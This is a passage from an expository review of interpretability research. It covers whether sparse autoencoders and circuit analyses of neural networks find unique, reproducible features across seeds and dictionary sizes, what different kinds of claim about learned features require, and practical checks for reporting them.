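Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that an SAE had found the network's basic features, because researchers also choose the dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, a unique, complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar entries in the smaller SAE. Others improved it when added, so they captured information it had missed. To test whether entries are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many entries were combinations of others, and these components often resembled the entries of a smaller SAE.

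In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used their own method to build a dictionary for the image model CLIP, which had an entry for golden retrievers. When they made the dictionary four times as large and allowed more active entries, six related entries appeared, including ones for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same general entry at both sizes. So whether "golden retriever" is one feature or six depends on the method as well as the size, even though the model's activations are identical in every case.

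### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues accept that SAEs may still be useful, and suggest choosing a size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as a pragmatic way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the network really uses. Either dictionary for the circle can describe every point on it, as two maps with different grids can both locate a town.

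*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that learn to solve differential equations. Three SAEs on the same network had an average matched similarity of only about 0.35. The paper's measure of how far causal effects can be localised was nevertheless stable across networks trained from different seeds, but this is only indirect evidence that several dictionaries for one network would lead to the same conclusion.

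Usefulness should also be tested separately, because an entry with a clear explanation may be a poor tool for changing a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how understandable another language model judged the entries to be with how well the entries could steer the original model's output. The rank correlation was only about 0.30, and it vanished among the entries that had the most effect on the original model's confidence.

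### Methods that improve agreement

One simple method is to penalise large weights in the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds. A small ℓ2 penalty raised the share of working entries that met a strict matching test from under 2% to about 35%. But it also eliminated about 90% of the entries, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE they examined most closely. The number of shared entries therefore rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600, and much of the percentage gain comes from the smaller dictionary. They suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 entries and no penalty would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

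Among entries with a valid explanation, steering also succeeded about twice as often with the penalty (13.0%) as without it (6.3%). But 115 of the 300 entries sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid explanation, and counting those as failures would reduce its rate to 8.0%.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the dictionary entries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable entries. The method requires several full training runs to produce one dictionary. The further training also made some entries less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

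Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, optimises the strengths separately for each input throughout training. An ordinary encoder estimates them in a single step, and errors in these estimates distort the updates to the dictionary. In one test on artificial data, the correlation between a ReLU SAE's strengths and the true ones was 0.83. Optimising the strengths for each input, with the same dictionary, raised it to 0.98. ConSDL also corrects the shrinkage that the ℓ1 penalty causes and discourages similar dictionary entries from being active together.

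Across two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's matched entries from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The correlation between the strengths improved more, by 13.3% over the best existing method. ConSDL needs more computation than an ordinary SAE because it solves an optimisation problem for every input. Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

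Their experiments also show why agreement should not be the only goal. Removing the term that discourages similar entries raised agreement on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 entries were near-duplicates. Using the same seed and data every time would give perfect agreement, but we would learn nothing about the network from it. On artificial data, where the true features are known, SAEs that agreed more across seeds tended to recover those features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for the entries. Those data consisted of sparse sums of fixed directions, which exactly matches the assumption behind SAEs, and it is not known how well the activations of real networks fit that assumption.

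## Which claims about learned features survive

If training picks one of many networks that do a task equally well, any feature of that network may be an accident of its training. A sceptic about interpretability can turn this worry into an argument:

1. Many solutions fit the training data equally well.
2. These solutions differ in their features.
3. Details of training determine which solution a network reaches.
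4. Therefore, the features that researchers find reflect the training run and not the task.

### From the premises to the conclusion

Overparameterised networks have many solutions, although more data and harder tasks reduce the number. These solutions can differ greatly in their features. In one simulation, Braun and colleagues let the weights of a two-layer linear network drift at random without changing its outputs. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working. However, their proofs cover every solution that exists, including ones that training may never reach. The training-order experiments of Lampinen and colleagues are better evidence that trained networks differ. There is good evidence that the starting point and the update rule determine which solution training reaches, but much less evidence that mini-batch noise does so in deep networks.

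Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the task may determine which solution training selects. Suppose a network computes w₂·w₁·x and the target is 4x. Every pair of weights with a product of 4 fits. With very weak weight decay, training favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is (2, 2) or its negative. For a target of 9x, it would be (3, 3) or its negative. Anyone who knows the task and the penalty can therefore calculate which solution training selects, apart from the sign.

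Without weight decay, the solution can depend on the starting point. Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts at (3, 0) ends at about (3.24, 1.23), while one that starts at (0.01, 0.01) ends at (2, 2). The sceptic's conclusion is reasonable for these two runs. To defend it in general, the sceptic has to show that the selected features vary between realistic training runs at the level of detail researchers use to describe them.

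The conclusion also concerns where features come from, and many interpretability claims don't. Suppose a researcher finds that a language model has a feature F, which is active when the text is in French. The researcher might claim any of the following:

- This network represents F.
- This network uses F.
- F matters more than another feature, G, because the network represents it more strongly.
- This list of features is complete.
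- Any network trained on this task will have F.

### Representing a feature

To show that a network represents a feature, researchers usually train a simple decoder to predict the feature from the hidden activity. If the decoder works on new inputs, the hidden activity contains information about the feature, however it arose, but training may not have produced it. In the experiments on random bits by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear decoder recovered the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. To show that training produced a representation, researchers therefore need to compare the trained network with the same network before training.

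*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem is widespread. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, decoders, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with stated uncertainty and testing it against alternatives.

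### Using a feature

A network uses a feature F if changing its internal representation of F changes the output in the expected way. The claim that a network uses F can be true regardless of how F was selected, because the experiment tests the finished weights and would give the same result if an engineer had set them by hand. It is harder to determine what a successful intervention shows.

When Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed a group of 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each.

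In an experiment by Yavuz, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activity was nearly constant across questions. The model's preference depended on that constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

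A second experiment used questions with two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, where the first step is to identify Simba. Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three model families, the model then ranked the first-step answer above the correct one. Replacing the activity of random neurons never had this effect. Activity copied from unrelated questions also typically removed most of the correct answer's advantage, though the size of this reduction is very uncertain, so part of the effect was general disruption.

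The full group of neurons was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, either of two non-overlapping subsets could change the preferred answer. These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. These findings are consistent with the claim that the model uses these neurons, but not with the claim that it depends on all of them.

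The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists what researchers assume when they replace activity in this way: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the replacement doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the measured output captures the property of interest. If any of these is false, an intervention can change the answer without showing how the network normally produces it.

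### Comparing features by their strength

It is much riskier to claim that F matters more than G because the network represents F more strongly. The order of training can change how strongly the network represents a feature without changing how accurately it outputs that feature, and so can a change to the weights that has no effect on the output.

Suppose one hidden unit represents F, another represents G, and both vary equally, so each feature explains half of the variance. Now add nine copies of the unit for F, all with outgoing weights of zero. F now explains 10/11 of the variance, or 91%, but the network's outputs are the same. Training may never produce this network, but the example shows why the variance a feature explains is not a measure of its importance.

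Researchers can compare the importance of features directly by replacing each feature's value with the value it takes on other inputs and measuring how much the output changes. The result depends on which inputs and which output they choose. For example, F may matter more for the language of the next word, and G for its meaning.

### Whether a network singles out one explanation

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, are compatible with only one value. The same concept applies to explanations of a network, and a very small example shows how some parts of an explanation can be identifiable while others are not.

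Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both copy it, and the network outputs 1 if 0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂ is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The output always equals x, and it still does if we set either hidden unit to zero and keep the other. The two units are equally small working parts, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simplest explanation.

The rule that combines the units is also unclear, because both units are 0 or both are 1 on every input, so "h₁ or h₂" and "h₁ and h₂" make the same predictions. We can separate the rules by setting h₁ to zero while x is 1. The sum is then 0.6 and the output stays at 1, so the rule is "or". If the threshold were 1, the output would fall to 0 and the rule would be "and". With the actual threshold of 0.5, either unit is enough, so the intervention cannot identify one unit that carries the answer.

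In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three units. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

The study used two methods that correspond to common practice. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then assigns a logical step to each unit. This method yielded 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each (45,543 in total).

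In the other method, researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate values. To test whether some units carry the value of "A or B", they run the network on (0, 0) but give those units the activity they have on (1, 0). The first algorithm above predicts that this swap will change the output from 0 to 1. If the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction after every such swap, the match is perfect. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

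The ambiguity grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions.

These counts depend on treating two circuits as different even if they differ by a single connection, and the circuit method runs each circuit alone, without examining what the rest of the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would also have to justify leaving components out. They accept that a researcher who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Still, the results show that an explanation can have perfect accuracy and perfect agreement under swaps without being the only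 one.

### Circuits in language models

Later work found the same ambiguity in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They used an optimiser to find a small set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, and both always ranked the correct name above the other. The researchers also found a working set of just three connections, and after removing any one of the three, they could still find another good set.

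It is less clear whether the full model uses both of the larger sets. When Chen, Jin and colleagues kept every connection except those in the first set, accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though the remaining connections included 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second set. Either the 96 connections that the two sets share matter a great deal, or other connections interfere with the second set. If they interfere, the second set shows what part of GPT-2 can do alone, which may differ from what that part does within the full model.

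Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, treat such differences as less serious. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that required copying an earlier token. The circuits came from tokens of different frequencies and from repeated searches, and differed in structure. But circuits from one frequency band generally worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their method detected the difference. The tests did not examine features inside a component, so circuits that look interchangeable at this level could still differ in their features.

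*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite for its own circuits. Different but defensible choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. The level of detail may also matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits of large components recur across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks, while circuits of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

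*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a yes-or-no match between algorithm and network is too rigid for partial explanations, and uses distances between computations instead. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still aims for a unique answer, and proves theorems about when a learned high-level causal model is identifiable.

### Complete lists

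If several explanations fit, a list of features or connections can be sufficient for a behaviour without being complete. The usual test can also overstate how well a list works, because many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including ones they did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

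A list of features that works on some inputs may fail on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task can perform poorly on another, and suggests that a model may process the two versions differently. With sparse autoencoders, the list also changes with the random seed and the dictionary size.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a list of features accounts for a stated behaviour, on stated inputs, to within a stated error. To support it, researchers would have to show that the listed features are enough to produce the behaviour on new inputs, and that the rest of the network can't produce it without them.

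### Any network trained on the task

The claim that any network trained on a task will have feature F is the most vulnerable to the sceptical argument, because it covers networks the researcher has not examined. No experiment on a single network can support it, however careful the interventions are. To support it, researchers need either a theorem showing that the task forces F or evidence from a varied sample of trained networks.

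Claims about learned features tend to hold up better when they describe large-scale structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured how components of small language models responded to different patterns in text. The overall arrangement was very similar across training seeds, but the details differed in ways the paper could not explain. Networks that learn different algorithms for modular addition may likewise share a more abstract algorithm, so a claim about what networks have in common should state the level of detail at which they agree.

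### Selection as a help to interpretability

One can also argue the opposite, that selection by training makes interpretability easier. If SGD reliably removes whatever is not needed to fit the data, networks will contain fewer accidental features, and separate runs will learn the same features more often. Beneventano and colleagues suggest that smaller batches make a network's features clearer and the network less dependent on its starting weights.

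Braun and colleagues added redundant units to trained ReLU networks, or rescaled existing ones, without changing the outputs. When they then added random noise to the weights, test error rose faster than in the original networks. A training process that favours weights that are robust to noise would therefore avoid some of these redundant or rescaled units. Ziyin and Chuang propose ranking learning algorithms by how little their representations depend on incidental circumstances. In their linear model, SGD ranks above gradient flow. If SGD is as consistent in practice, the features it learns are not arbitrary, although the sceptic is right that training selects them.

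However, a repeatable representation may still be hard to read, because agreement up to rotation and scale leaves open what the individual neurons encode.

Sparsity does not guarantee repeatability either. In the example with two coefficients and one data point, (0, 1) and (2, 0) each have one non-zero coefficient. If training favors such solutions, the starting weights or mini-batches may determine which one it reaches, and researchers will then find different features in different runs. The opposing case therefore needs evidence that training selects the same sparse solution each time.

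### Practical checks

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis on the same network. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-entry sparse autoencoder from five seeds. On average, 14 of the 15 entries matched between runs, although one pair of runs matched on only 12. This is good evidence that the small dictionary is stable across seeds.

Summary figures can stay nearly the same even when the individual features change. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries from different seeds and counted how many of their entries persisted, meaning that they had matches in all the larger dictionaries. For two seeds with dictionaries of 32,768 entries, only 54.5% of the entries matched between seeds, but the share that persisted was almost the same for both, at 48.5% and 48.8%. Researchers should therefore report which entries persist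 as well as how many.

To test a claim about training, researchers have to retrain the network itself, changing the starting weights, the order of the data, the batch size and the optimiser one at a time. They should compare only networks with similar losses and outputs. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, but researchers can use smaller models or continue training from a saved copy, although the second method reveals only effects that arise after the copy was saved.

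A few training runs can't show that a feature appears almost every time. If it appears in all of five independent runs, as many as 45% of such runs could still lack it, at the 95% confidence level. If it appears in all of 50 runs, the limit falls to about 6%. These figures apply only to the kinds of run sampled, so 50 runs with Adam are weak evidence about SGD.

Researchers should also intervene on the matched features in every run, because two features can respond to the same inputs but affect the output differently. Zeroing a feature, replacing it with its average, and replacing it with its value on another input test different things, as the capital-city experiment showed. When several sets of neurons or connections work, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This identifies a stable core but can discard real alternatives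 that appear in only a few runs.

A useful report would state how often each feature appeared across runs, which changes to training removed it, how the researchers matched features between runs, and how many matches they would expect by chance. It would also include features that appeared in only one run. These are poor evidence about the task, but anyone monitoring or editing that particular network may need to know about them.
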